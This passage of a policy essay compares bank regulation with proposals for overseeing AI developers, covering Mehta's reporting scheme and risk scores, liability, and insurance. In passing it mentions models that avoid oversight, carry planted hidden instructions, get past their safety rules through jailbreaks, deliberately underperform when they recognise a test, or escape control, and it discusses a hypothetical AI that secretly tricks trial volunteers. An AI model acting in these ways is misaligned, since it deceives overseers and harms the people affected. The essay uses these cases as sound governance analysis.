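The Act divides duties among model providers, providers of AI systems that use those models, and deployers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division works poorly for AI agents because of the "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge are so scattered that no participant can see the whole risk or answer for it.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order medicines. It bought the agent from a software firm, which built it on a developer's model, and the agent looks up products in an online catalogue run by a fourth company. One day the catalogue starts listing doses in different units. The agent orders a tenth of what the hospital needs, and patients go without treatment.

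The hospital notices the problem first but cannot inspect the model. The software firm tested its agent with the old catalogue. The developer doesn't know that anyone orders medicines with its model. Companies must report a serious incident only if they can establish a causal link to their own system or model, and here each can reasonably suspect another. The catalogue company isn't one of the three kinds of participant named in the Act, so under the Act its cooperation depends mainly on contracts.

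The strongest criticism concerns information. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act assumes that companies further down the chain can manage risks with the documents they receive from those above them, but these documents may be out of date or too general. The companies would also need tools to monitor and stop an agent. As a first step, the researchers suggest that the AI Office or another central body gather the reports that companies already file under the Act. This body would resemble Svetlova's intermediary, except that it could demand answers.

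Dividing the duties still has an advantage over leaving them with everyone, because somebody must test the model and the hospital knows whom to ask for the results. The rules are weaker after a failure. When a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, causes a serious incident, the Act requires national authorities to respond. When a general-purpose model is the cause, the Commission decides whether to respond, and under the Code the provider proposes the response. The patients can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue, so they would need a claim under another law.

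Laws in California and New York avoid some of these problems by putting duties on large developers instead of classifying each model, much as bank supervisors designate a whole bank rather than its loans. Mehta would also designate AI laboratories. A designated developer could not escape its duties by splitting its work among several smaller models. But the software firm and the catalogue company would be too small for any of these lists, even if half the hospitals in Europe ordered through them.

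## Capital buffers for banks and safety buffers for AI developers

After designating a company as systemic, authorities must decide how heavy its extra duties should be. For banks, they mainly require extra capital, and more of it as risk grows. Mehta proposes a similar system for AI developers, modelled on Basel III, the international banking standards that followed the 2008 crisis. How much to expect of his plan depends partly on how well the banking tools work.

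### Risk-weighted capital

The capital rule in the example of the fifty banks treated all assets alike. Basel rules instead give each type of asset a weight that reflects its risk. Suppose a bank owns $100 million each of government bonds, home loans and company loans, with invented weights of 0%, 50% and 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are

(0 × $100 million) + (0.5 × $100 million) + (1 × $100 million) = $150 million

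If the bank needs capital of at least 8% of that total, it must have $12 million. Selling the company loans and buying government bonds would reduce the requirement to $4 million. Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money does, so the rule gives it a reason to prefer safer assets.

It also gives the bank a reason to look for assets that are riskier than their official weights suggest, as Castellano explains in *Don't Call It a Failure*. Suppose the bank keeps its company loans but insures them with swaps from a highly rated seller, which lowers the loans' weight to 20%. The requirement drops from $12 million to $5.6 million, but the bank's safety now depends on whether the seller can pay. A few months before it nearly collapsed, AIG reported that it had sold a large majority of its swaps to banks that wanted to reduce their capital requirements, so rules meant to protect banks had helped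 create the demand for those swaps.

### The countercyclical buffer

Loans look safest in a boom, so risk-weighted requirements do little to restrain lending when restraint would be most useful. In a slump, losses reduce capital, and banks cut lending to stay above the minimum. Basel III therefore added a countercyclical buffer, which banks build up during booms and may use during slumps.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how each country calculates a starting figure. Its authorities divide total credit to households and companies by GDP and compare the result with its long-term trend. If the ratio is no more than 2 percentage points above trend, the extra requirement is zero. From 10 points it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In between it rises in a straight line:

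buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points gives 1.25%, so the bank with $150 million of risk-weighted assets would need almost $1.9 million on top of its $12 million.

Every bank that lends in the country has to meet the requirement, whether or not it helped to cause the boom. This suits unstructured collective harm well, because the authorities only have to measure total credit, without showing that any one bank's loans were decisive. They also count credit from other lenders, so they can detect a boom even if lending moves away from banks.

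Authorities give banks up to 12 months' notice before raising the buffer but can release it at once. Their main aim is to keep banks lending through a crisis, and slowing the boom is a welcome side effect.

The starting figure can mislead. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP, exactly on trend, and GDP then falls by 5%. The ratio rises to about 158% although nobody has borrowed more. If the trend stayed at 150%, the formula would give a buffer of 1.8% during a recession. The Basel Committee therefore tells authorities to use their judgement.

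European authorities have used a great deal of discretion in setting countercyclical capital buffers. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, find that the authorities follow neither the Basel formula, which is based on how far the credit-to-GDP ratio is above its long-run trend, nor the indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends. The authorities may have been ignoring useful information, since *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* argues that this gap is a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises.

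### Stress tests and resolution plans

In a stress test, supervisors estimate whether banks would still have enough capital after a hypothetical shock. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) reports the results of the first big American test, which covered the 19 largest banking groups. At the end of 2008, the groups' capital, by the main measure, was 10.7% of their risk-weighted assets, but only about half of it was common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

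The supervisors imagined a recession deeper than most forecasters expected. In that scenario, the 19 groups would lose about $599 billion in two years, including 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher loss rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Income from ordinary business would cover about $363 billion. Ten groups would need another $185 billion to keep enough common equity. By the time the results appeared in May, asset sales, other changes and better earnings had reduced the amount needed to $74.6 billion.

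Supervisors normally keep such findings secret, but this time they published each group's figures to calm the markets. The ten groups that needed more capital had until November to raise it. The Federal Reserve (2009) then reported that nine had done so. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, expected to get the rest from the government.

Publishing bad results could have started a run on the weakest banks. The Treasury may have helped prevent one by offering beforehand to supply capital to any banking group that could not raise it privately. The test's success was therefore partly due to the government's financial backing.

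Systemic banks write resolution plans, or "living wills", which are meant to let them be wound down without harming the financial system or using public money. Shareholders are supposed to lose first. When the Swiss authorities set Credit Suisse's plan aside, they also changed that order by emergency decree. Holders of certain bonds lost more than $18 billion, according to Castellano, while shareholders received UBS shares worth $3.25 billion. Silicon Valley Bank did not have to submit a plan, because in 2018 Congress had raised the asset threshold for the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion.

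### Evidence that the tools work

In its *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* (2022), the Basel Committee concluded that its reforms were an important reason why banks had become more resilient, and found no considerable evidence that the reforms had harmed lending. The Committee was judging its own standards, and it attributed the improvement only partly to them, since banks were also recovering from the crisis.

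Covid-19 was many countries' first chance to release the countercyclical buffer in a downturn, as Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) note in a review of 33 countries. Castellano, who is otherwise critical of the rules, thinks the release reduced the economic damage. The Basel Committee is more cautious about the evidence from the pandemic, because governments were also spending heavily to support the economy. Some countries now keep the buffer above zero even in normal times, a practice covered in A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024). This seems sensible, because credit figures can't be used to predict a pandemic.

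The case for holding more capital is therefore fairly good, but there is much less evidence that authorities can adjust capital levels skilfully over time. Authorities also did not use the one large resolution plan that a crisis has tested.

### A reporting system for AI developers

Mehta would start with the models that developers use internally. These are often the most capable versions, and most laws apply only when a company puts a model on the market. His plan has two parts, a reporting system and safety buffers.

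The people who discover a danger, such as a developer's own testers or independent researchers, report it to a government coordinator. They report four kinds of problem:

- dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattacks or biology
- signs that a model is acquiring resources or avoiding oversight
- thefts of models and other security breaches
- faults in a model's safety training, such as hidden instructions that someone has planted

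The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and sends each to a working group of experts independent of the developer. The group has already agreed how to respond to such a report, for example by cutting the model off from the network. The many unresolved warnings at Silicon Valley Bank are a good reason to agree on the response in advance.

In the American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls sensitive exports, would receive the reports. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would assess them. Neither has the power to require such reports. Mehta therefore proposes a voluntary trial that could later become law, but until then a developer could ignore the working group.

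The coordinator would also compare reports from different companies. If the same jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) works on two developers' models within a short period, the cause may be something the developers share. Mehta lists possible links, including training data, cloud companies, software tools, test suites and staff who move between employers. This comparison is the most clearly macroprudential part of the plan, because no developer can make it alone.

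### Three measures and a worked example

The second part of the plan uses three measures to decide how strict the controls on a model should be. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, measured in arithmetic operations. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R each range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry so far.

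Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly people have attacked the model to find weaknesses:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

An hour counts for more if the tester is independent of the developer and can examine the model's inner workings.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely when people try to mislead it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. Mehta does not give a formula for it.

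His example is an invented Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one company. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, because it can use many tools and work for a long time but can't release code by itself. Its reach is 0.15, since it can write to a system that feeds code into the company's products. This gives

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The developer has disclosed only some of what the model can do, so the autonomy score could be as high as 0.85 and the reach score as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the upper figures, to make secrecy costly:

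3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest class starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the model falls into it only because of the uncertainty.

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| A hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

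The minimum for this class is 1,000 weighted hours, so the model needs more testing. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The developer must therefore isolate the model, stop it from writing to the product code until an independent auditor has checked it, and give it no new users or tools. Outside evaluators must also test it again.

The weights favour independent testing less than they appear to. The developer could make up the missing 412 hours with 1,373 more hours from its own team, less than a working year for one person. It could also meet the whole minimum with 3,334 hours of its own testing and no outside testers. Mehta wants to discount repeated tests of the same weakness, which would help, but a separate minimum for independent hours would be simpler.

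Nobody has tested the plan. Mehta's paper contains no experiments, and its thresholds and access weights are illustrations that a trial would have to replace.

### The Capability Surge Index

Mehta's counterpart to the credit gap is the Capability Surge Index, which measures how fast the combined ECAR of the leading developers has grown over the past few weeks or quarters. The coordinator would also consider how quickly models are improving on standard tests, and whether any has shown an ability that developers had agreed to treat as dangerous. It would tighten controls when progress speeds up and relax them when it slows. Like a banking authority, the coordinator would have to explain its decision with reference to the index but would not have to follow the index.

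ECAR measures autonomy and reach relative to the highest level in the industry. If every developer's models become twice as autonomous in a year, their autonomy scores stay the same, and the index does not change unless computing power also grows. It could therefore miss the kind of industry-wide surge it is supposed to detect. The Basel score for systemic banks has the same weakness, but it only has to rank banks against each other, whereas this index has to track the whole industry over time. A fixed scale for autonomy would solve the problem.

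Mehta doesn't say how large a surge should trigger tighter controls. The Basel Committee chose thresholds of 2 and 10 points after studying past banking crises, but there has been no comparable series of AI crises. The European evidence is also discouraging, because authorities often set a formula aside when they are allowed to.

Safety buffers also differ from capital, which banks build up in a boom and use in a slump. Testing and restrictions on use can prevent or limit an accident, but a developer cannot use last year's testing to pay for this year's damage. Relaxing the controls when progress slows is also harder to justify, because people may keep giving existing models more work and more access. Mehta argues that rules that are visibly relaxed are more likely to survive changes of government, but this is a political reason for relaxing them rather than a safety one.

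### Six Basel tools and their counterparts

Mehta pairs six banking tools with versions for AI, and names existing rules that already do part of the job.

| In banking | In Mehta's plan | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Testing, audits and restrictions based on the three measures | No full equivalent |
| Extra requirements for systemic banks | Stricter duties for "Systemically Important AI Institutions" | Designation of models under the EU AI Act |
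| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten during a surge | Nothing |
| Public disclosure of risks and capital | Publication of computing use, safety results and incident numbers | Some duties under the AI Act, and voluntary reports |
| Living wills | Plans for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model | Some earlier pledges to pause, which Anthropic has since replaced |
| Technical experts at the central bank | A government unit that can check developers' claims | Testing bodies in the UK, the US and the EU |

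None of the six is a stress test. The plan's closest equivalent is a series of exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, simulating, for example, an employee's attempt to steal a model. Mehta would measure how quickly people respond and whether they follow the agreed steps. In a closer equivalent of the 2009 test, all the leading developers would face the same simulated emergency at once, and each developer's results would be published.

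### Where banks and AI developers differ

Because a bank's accounts have to balance, an auditor who knows its assets and debts also knows its capital. No such rule connects a model's autonomy to its reach or its training. Using the lowest plausible scores for Model X instead of the highest gives an ECAR of 1.65 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of the figure that put it in the strictest class. Mehta concedes that this kind of "capital" is harder to verify. His rule of assuming the worst when a developer is secretive is a good partial answer, but it does not help when a developer discloses everything and experts still disagree.

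Banks also have creditors who can charge them more, or leave, as soon as the banks look unsafe. Such creditors badly misjudged AIG for years, but falling prices did lead Goldman Sachs to demand collateral more than a year before the rescue. Mehta acknowledges that nothing similar continuously prices the danger from an AI developer. Share prices are a poor substitute because they reflect expected profit rather than harm to the public. Publishing the three measures would give outsiders something to react to, but customers or legislators would still have to choose to react.

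Credit booms last for years, while AI developers can make large advances in weeks or a few quarters, so a year's notice of stricter rules would often come too late. Mehta answers this fairly well by using a shorter measuring period and tightening controls at once when a model passes an agreed danger point. That works for dangers testers already know how to look for, but less well for new ones or when a model recognises a test and deliberately performs worse, which researchers have shown some models can do.

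The last and most serious difference is that governments can intervene when a bank's buffer proves too small. The central bank can lend to the bank, and the Treasury stood ready to provide capital after the 2009 stress test. If an AI system escaped control, no authority could supply anything comparable to offset its spread. Mehta accepts that this makes prevention more important. It also means that copying the size of banks' safety margins would be a mistake, since governments set those margins knowing that they could step in.

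Mehta considers the objection that a scheme built on such weak measurements might give false assurance. He replies that he is borrowing the purpose of the banking tools rather than their exact form, and that trials would correct the measures or show that they don't work. This reply is enough to justify a trial, but a trial can show how quickly a working group reacts far more easily than it can show that a model with a robustness score of 0.75 is safe. Until there is better evidence, it would be wiser to use the scores only to justify adding controls, not to exempt a model from them.

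### Gaming and abuse by the state

Large banks can calculate some risk weights with their own models, which gives them an incentive to choose favourable assumptions. Basel III now limits the benefit by requiring a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, the capital it needs rises from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion.

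Mehta wants similar protection for ECAR. Any trained evaluator could use standard tables to score autonomy and reach, developers would publish both their own result and the standard one, and auditors could penalise false scores. But the standard method behind the bank rule draws on long records of which loans went bad, while a table for autonomy would rest mainly on expert opinion. A minimum based on that table could therefore be equally wrong for every developer.

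He also argues that a developer could not avoid stricter controls by neglecting tests, because low testing hours and low robustness each trigger them. This protects against gaming one measure at a time. But a developer could still buy cheap testing hours from its own staff and train the model to do well on the robustness tests, which would improve all three figures without making the model much safer. Regularly using new, secret tests would make this harder.

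The government could misuse the system as well. Mehta warns that a coordinator might use safety reports to spy on developers' abilities, force them to build secret access into their models, or punish a company out of political favour. He would restrict what the government may collect and use, let courts review its decisions, add an oversight board with members from outside government, and end the system unless lawmakers renewed it.

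These protections are sensible, but the strongest ones, penalties for officials and a right to go to court, need legislation. The scheme would begin as a voluntary trial without it, so officials would be collecting sensitive reports before those protections existed. Mehta wants the safeguards in place from the start, but the only really dependable one during a trial is to collect very little. Sending the reports to an agency that controls exports adds to the difficulty, because developers might fear that it would use a safety warning to block their sales abroad.

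### Castellano's objection to the banking model

Mehta treats post-2008 regulation as a success worth copying with care, but Castellano thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of the financial system. He says regulators assume that markets tend towards balance and that crises are outside disturbances that the right rule can correct. He argues that crises grow out of the same borrowing, copying and innovation that make finance useful. Rules are part of this process because firms change what they do in response.

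Many banks, for example, use records of ordinary gains and losses to estimate the most they are likely to lose over a short period, such as ten days. Each bank treats a crisis as independent of its own behaviour, though it may be about to sell the same bonds as everyone else. Castellano says the Federal Reserve's stress tests have a similar fault, because they calculate how each bank would respond to a shock but not how the banks' responses would affect one another. The fifty banks in the earlier example might all pass these tests.

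Rules can also cause unintended harm. After 2008, supervisors added a simple limit on bank borrowing that ignored risk weights, partly because banks had exploited the weights. When frightened investors tried to sell US government bonds in 2020, the limit discouraged banks from buying them. The Federal Reserve had to buy huge amounts and temporarily relax the rule. Stricter rules for banks have also helped less regulated lenders grow.

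Castellano would rather govern finance the way governments try to govern floods and epidemics. This would mean assuming that crises will recur, looking for weaknesses in the whole system, and agreeing in advance what everyone should do before, during and after a crisis. A bank's plan would cover how it could help stop trouble from spreading as well as how it could close. Banks with a specific weakness, such as exposure to rising interest rates, would have to hold extra capital regardless of their size. Such a rule might have applied to Silicon Valley Bank.

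His criticism applies better to risk weights and stress tests than to the countercyclical buffer, which is based on the idea that lending booms themselves create danger. He also doesn't show that disaster planning works better, and his account of Covid-19 includes uncoordinated national responses and contradictory advice about face masks.

Even so, his argument raises a problem for anyone who copies the banking rules. Mehta's three measures score each model separately, as risk weights score each loan. His coordinator would notice if two companies' models had the same fault, but might not notice until afterwards if sound models caused harm by reacting to one another, as the trading programs did in 2010. Regulation could also make developers more alike. To compare robustness scores, the coordinator would need to give all developers the same tests, and they would then all tend to overlook whatever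 the tests left out. Mehta himself counts shared test suites among the links through which trouble could spread. Using several sets of tests would be safer, though it would make the scores harder to compare.

Disaster planning also has a lesson for living wills. If hospitals and tax offices rely on a dangerous model, the developer's plan for shutting it down is not enough. Staff there also need to know how they will work without it from the first day.

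### Harm among deployers

Buffers at developers would do little about many of the harms in the earlier cases. Mehta leaves models on public sale for a later stage, so the first version of his plan would not cover the software that screens job applicants. Extending it would not be enough. Suppose a hiring model took 10²³ operations to train, has an autonomy of 0.05 and reaches 30% as far as the most widely used model:

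10²³ × 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5 × 10²¹

That is about 33,000 times too low for the strictest class, even if the model rejects the same people at hundreds of employers. More of the usual testing would not reveal the problem either, because the robustness score measures whether a model follows its safety rules, not whether its mistakes repeatedly affect the same people.

Gradual disempowerment is a harder case. A limit on how fast developers may add users would slow adoption everywhere at once, without anyone having to persuade thousands of firms. The countercyclical buffer can work in the same way, because it makes credit more expensive for all of a bank's customers. But deployers could turn to smaller developers or to models that anyone can download, just as borrowers turn to less regulated lenders.

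The Basel Committee dealt with that problem, at least in its measurements, by counting all credit, whoever supplied it. A comparable measure for AI would count how much of an activity depends on AI, whichever models people use, rather than how capable the best models are. For example, a health ministry could find out every year what share of hospitals could not order medicines for a week without AI. If the share rose quickly, the ministry could require all hospitals to keep trained staff and a working alternative. Such a reserve would be closer to bank capital than Mehta's testing hours are, because a hospital could use it on the day a model failed. The ministry would still have to choose the level at which to act without any record of past failures, and each hospital would have to pay for staff it hoped not to need.

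## Making those who create the risk bear the losses

A hospital that pays for spare staff protects its patients from the risks of its own reliance on AI. The firms that turned risky mortgages into bonds before 2008 had less reason to be careful, because they expected investors to bear most of the losses. In 2010 the US Congress tried to change this with section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which makes firms that bundle and sell loans keep part of the risk. Economists and lawyers have also proposed taxes, damages and compulsory insurance to make firms pay for harm to outsiders, though a firm can cause far more harm than it could pay for.

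### The 5% rule

*Credit Risk Retention* (Federal Register, 2014) contains the rule that six US agencies wrote to carry out section 941. A firm that bundles loans into bonds must keep at least 5% of the credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay. It may not hedge that share or pass it on, since otherwise it could shed the risk by buying a credit default swap. The agencies explain that some lenders relaxed their standards before the crisis because they expected to sell the loans and keep little or none of the risk.

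The firm can choose how to keep its 5%. Suppose it bundles $1 billion of loans into bonds, and defaults later cost $40 million. The firm loses $2 million if it kept 5% of every slice of the bonds, but all $40 million if it kept the $50 million slice that takes the first losses. Suppose also that it could have halved the losses by spending $5 million on checking borrowers' incomes, and that investors couldn't see whether it did. The checks would have saved the firm $1 million in the first case and $20 million in the second, so it would have had a reason to make them only in the second case.

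A firm doesn't have to keep any of the risk if every loan in the bundle is a "qualified residential mortgage". Regulators based this category on an existing consumer-protection standard. It doesn't limit the size of the loan relative to the value of the house or test the borrower's credit history (Mondaq, *Final US Credit Risk Retention Rules Adopted*). Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, cites research that questions both omissions, because loan-to-value ratio and credit history help to predict default. The exemption weakens the rule most in the mortgage market, where the crisis began.

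The rule also covers less than it did in 2014. The agencies had refused to exempt managers who bundle company loans bought on the open market, but a court ruled in 2018 that the rule does not apply to them. In February 2026, British regulators proposed more ways to comply with their own version and asked whether it should still apply to such bundles, according to Mondaq's *FCA And PRA Publish Consultation Papers On Reforming The UK Securitisation Framework* (2026).

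### Safer loans and riskier banks

Furfine compared commercial property mortgages under the rule with the roughly 60% that were exempt. Interest rates on loans under the rule were about 0.47 percentage points higher, or $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan. These loans were also smaller for the same building, by about 3.6% of its value. Fewer of them ran into trouble, even after Furfine allowed for such differences. *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* also finds a lower chance of default, and slower growth in credit.

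Banks may have made up for the safer loans by taking risks elsewhere. Cheng (2023), in *Mandatory Retention Rules and Bank Risk*, looked at US banks that issue bonds backed by home loans. After the rule took effect, the share of their loans in arrears fell by 0.3 percentage points on average, but the ratio of their risk-weighted assets to total assets rose by 2 percentage points. Cheng attributes the added risk to the expense of keeping part of each bundle, because limited liability makes a gamble attractive to a bank with higher costs. In his model, monitoring and risk-taking rise together only when the required share is too high, so he concludes that 5% is too much. That conclusion depends on the model, but the rise in risk is a reason not to judge such a rule by loan quality alone.

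The agencies wanted to align the interests of the firms that sell bonds with those of the investors who buy them, who chose to take the risk. A firm that keeps a $50 million slice can lose at most $50 million on it, even if its loans help start a recession that puts other people out of work. People who didn't buy the bonds benefit only indirectly, through better loans.

An AI developer could similarly bear 5% of the losses that faults in its model cause for a hospital or bank renting the model. This would give the developer some reason to look for faults before they cause losses. The arrangement would not help a job applicant whom the model wrongly rejects, because the employer renting the model has no loss to share.

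### A tax on the shortfall in a crisis

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, derive a tax that would make each bank take account of the damage to outsiders. They define a crisis as a time when the capital of all banks together falls below a set fraction of their assets. A bank's shortfall is the amount by which its own capital would then be below the same fraction of its own assets. Leaving out a fixed sum and some adjustments for the cost of capital and public money, the tax is

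chance of default × expected loss on default that the government covers

\+ chance of a crisis × expected shortfall in a crisis × cost to the economy of each missing dollar

Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of assets and need capital of 8%, or $8 billion. In a crisis, bank A would have $2 billion left and bank B $7 billion. If the chance of a crisis is 2% a year and each missing dollar costs the economy $3, the second part of the tax is

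A: 0.02 × $6 billion × 3 = $360 million

B: 0.02 × $1 billion × 3 = $60 million

If A also has a 1% chance of a default that would cost its lenders $5 billion, and the government guarantees 60% of its debt, A owes another $30 million. It can reduce its bill by holding more capital or by choosing assets that keep their value when other banks are in trouble.

Like the countercyclical buffer, the tax does not require proof that any one bank was decisive. In the model, once the banks' total capital falls below the line, each further dollar of shortfall does the same damage, so every bank's shortfall makes the crisis worse. A bank that fails alone does no such damage. Acharya and colleagues cite Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 without disrupting the wider system. Pedersen (2018) adds that capital requirements or compulsory insurance against systemic losses could give banks the same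 incentives as the tax.

To set the tax, a regulator needs to estimate the chance of a crisis and each bank's shortfall if one occurs. Crises are too rare to provide much data, so Acharya and colleagues estimate the shortfall from ordinary bad days. They take the stock market's worst 5% of days in a year, about 12 days, and calculate the average fall in the bank's shares on those days. They combine this with the bank's leverage, which is its assets relative to the market value of its shares.

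By June 2007, shares in the investment bank Bear Stearns had lost an average of 3.15% on bad days for the market, and the bank's assets were more than 25 times its market value. It came first in a ranking of large US financial firms that combined these two measures, ahead of Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. The researchers chose the ranking's weights to fit the losses that followed, so this result is less impressive than it looks. The government's 2009 stress test provides better evidence. Banks whose shares lost more on bad days also tended to have larger capital shortfalls in the test, with a correlation of about 0.6. Regulators had spent two months examining the banks' books to find those shortfalls.

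### Could anyone calculate the tax for AI?

A full AI version is not currently possible. Nobody has a figure for the yearly chance of a system-wide AI disaster, no threshold like finance's 8% line marks when one has begun, and developers' share prices do not track harm to the public.

Regulators could probably calculate a narrower version for breakdowns. They could pick the worst 5% of days for AI and cloud services, and ask hospitals and banks how much essential work stopped because of each supplier. A developer whose failures tend to coincide with everyone else's would pay more. But regulators would learn very little from these figures about the danger that an AI system might escape control, because a day of outages is not a small version of that event.

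Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks that taxes are better suited to climate change than to AI. It is fairly clear how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to the danger, but no one can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. He expects that an AI developer's conduct will be hard to price in advance, but that a harm will be easier to trace to a system and the people behind it. The break-ins during AI tests in 2026 could be traced in this way, but the repeated rejections in hiring are much harder to trace because nobody could see them without the vendor's records.

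### Harm that exceeds what a firm owns

Weil would make liability the main way to govern AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he favours strict liability, under which even careful developers would pay for the harm their systems cause, and compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Courts would not have to decide how much care was reasonable. Developers would also have a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas a rule that requires only reasonable care gives them little reason to go beyond established practice.

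Strict liability still fails when the damage exceeds the firm's wealth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

but the developer can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

If the developer could halve the danger by spending $3 billion, the public would be $5 billion better off on average. But the developer would save only $500 million in expected payments, so it would refuse if it cared only about profit. Lawyers would call this developer judgment-proof, because a court could not collect everything it owed.

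Weil's solution is to charge developers for catastrophes that didn't happen. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't find enough volunteers and secretly tricks people into joining. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each. The jury decides that putting this system to use also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of

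0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the 100 victims would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer can pay this, but no one could collect damages after the catastrophe.

The calculation assumes that a dangerous system will first cause a smaller accident that reveals the danger. If only one such system in ten does so, developers can expect to pay $200 million per system, a tenth of the expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such warnings are unlikely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also grants that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much to prevent the large ones. He would therefore base the damages on how closely the two are linked, which is even harder for a jury to judge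 than the size of the catastrophe.

American courts would resist as well. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation are constitutional. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He argues that state courts or legislatures could relax the malice requirement, but a statute might not remove the constitutional limit.

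### Liability law and insurance in 2026

The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Instead, new EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove that the company was careless, and a court can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so they would not help a rejected job applicant.

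American claims rest mainly on state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. Both developments help people who can identify the company that harmed them.

Many insurers have been trying to avoid these risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that three insurers, including AIG, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million at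 one company, but not one developer's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Common exposure is also a problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year. If all the firms rely on one model and fail together, it will usually pay nothing, but each year it has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs about a hundred times as much in reserve in the second case.

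### Making developers insure themselves

Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money in place of insurance. He was still presenting this plan in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026). In the example of the $100 billion developer, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion a year. The $3 billion safety measure would reduce the premium to $5 billion and so pay for itself.

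However, no insurer could provide full cover. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital in 2025, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. A realistic requirement would cover only part of the harm, so the developer would save correspondingly less by being careful.

Insurance can also make firms more careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this effect. They can fund safety research, inspect firms, charge more for bad practices or refuse coverage. But insurers have charged too little to win customers, and have encouraged firms to comply superficially or hide information. Trout expects insurance to do most good against rare catastrophes that harm people other than a firm's customers, because customers are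 less likely to punish a company for harming strangers than for selling faulty products.

Trout therefore proposes a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, who would own it jointly. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because the risk would then never leave the company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance, though it did not pay for the research.

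A joint insurer would see several developers' safety records, which METR's team at Anthropic cannot do. But the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it, and they would benefit from a low estimate of the danger until that estimate proved wrong, much as AIG and its customers did.

### The nuclear industry's shared fund

The United States has used a similar arrangement for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the main features of such schemes. The reactor's operator pays whether or not it was at fault, and all claims go to the operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made a faulty part. Private insurers share the first layer of losses, and the government provides a backstop.

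In the current American version, each site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators founded an institute that inspects their plants.

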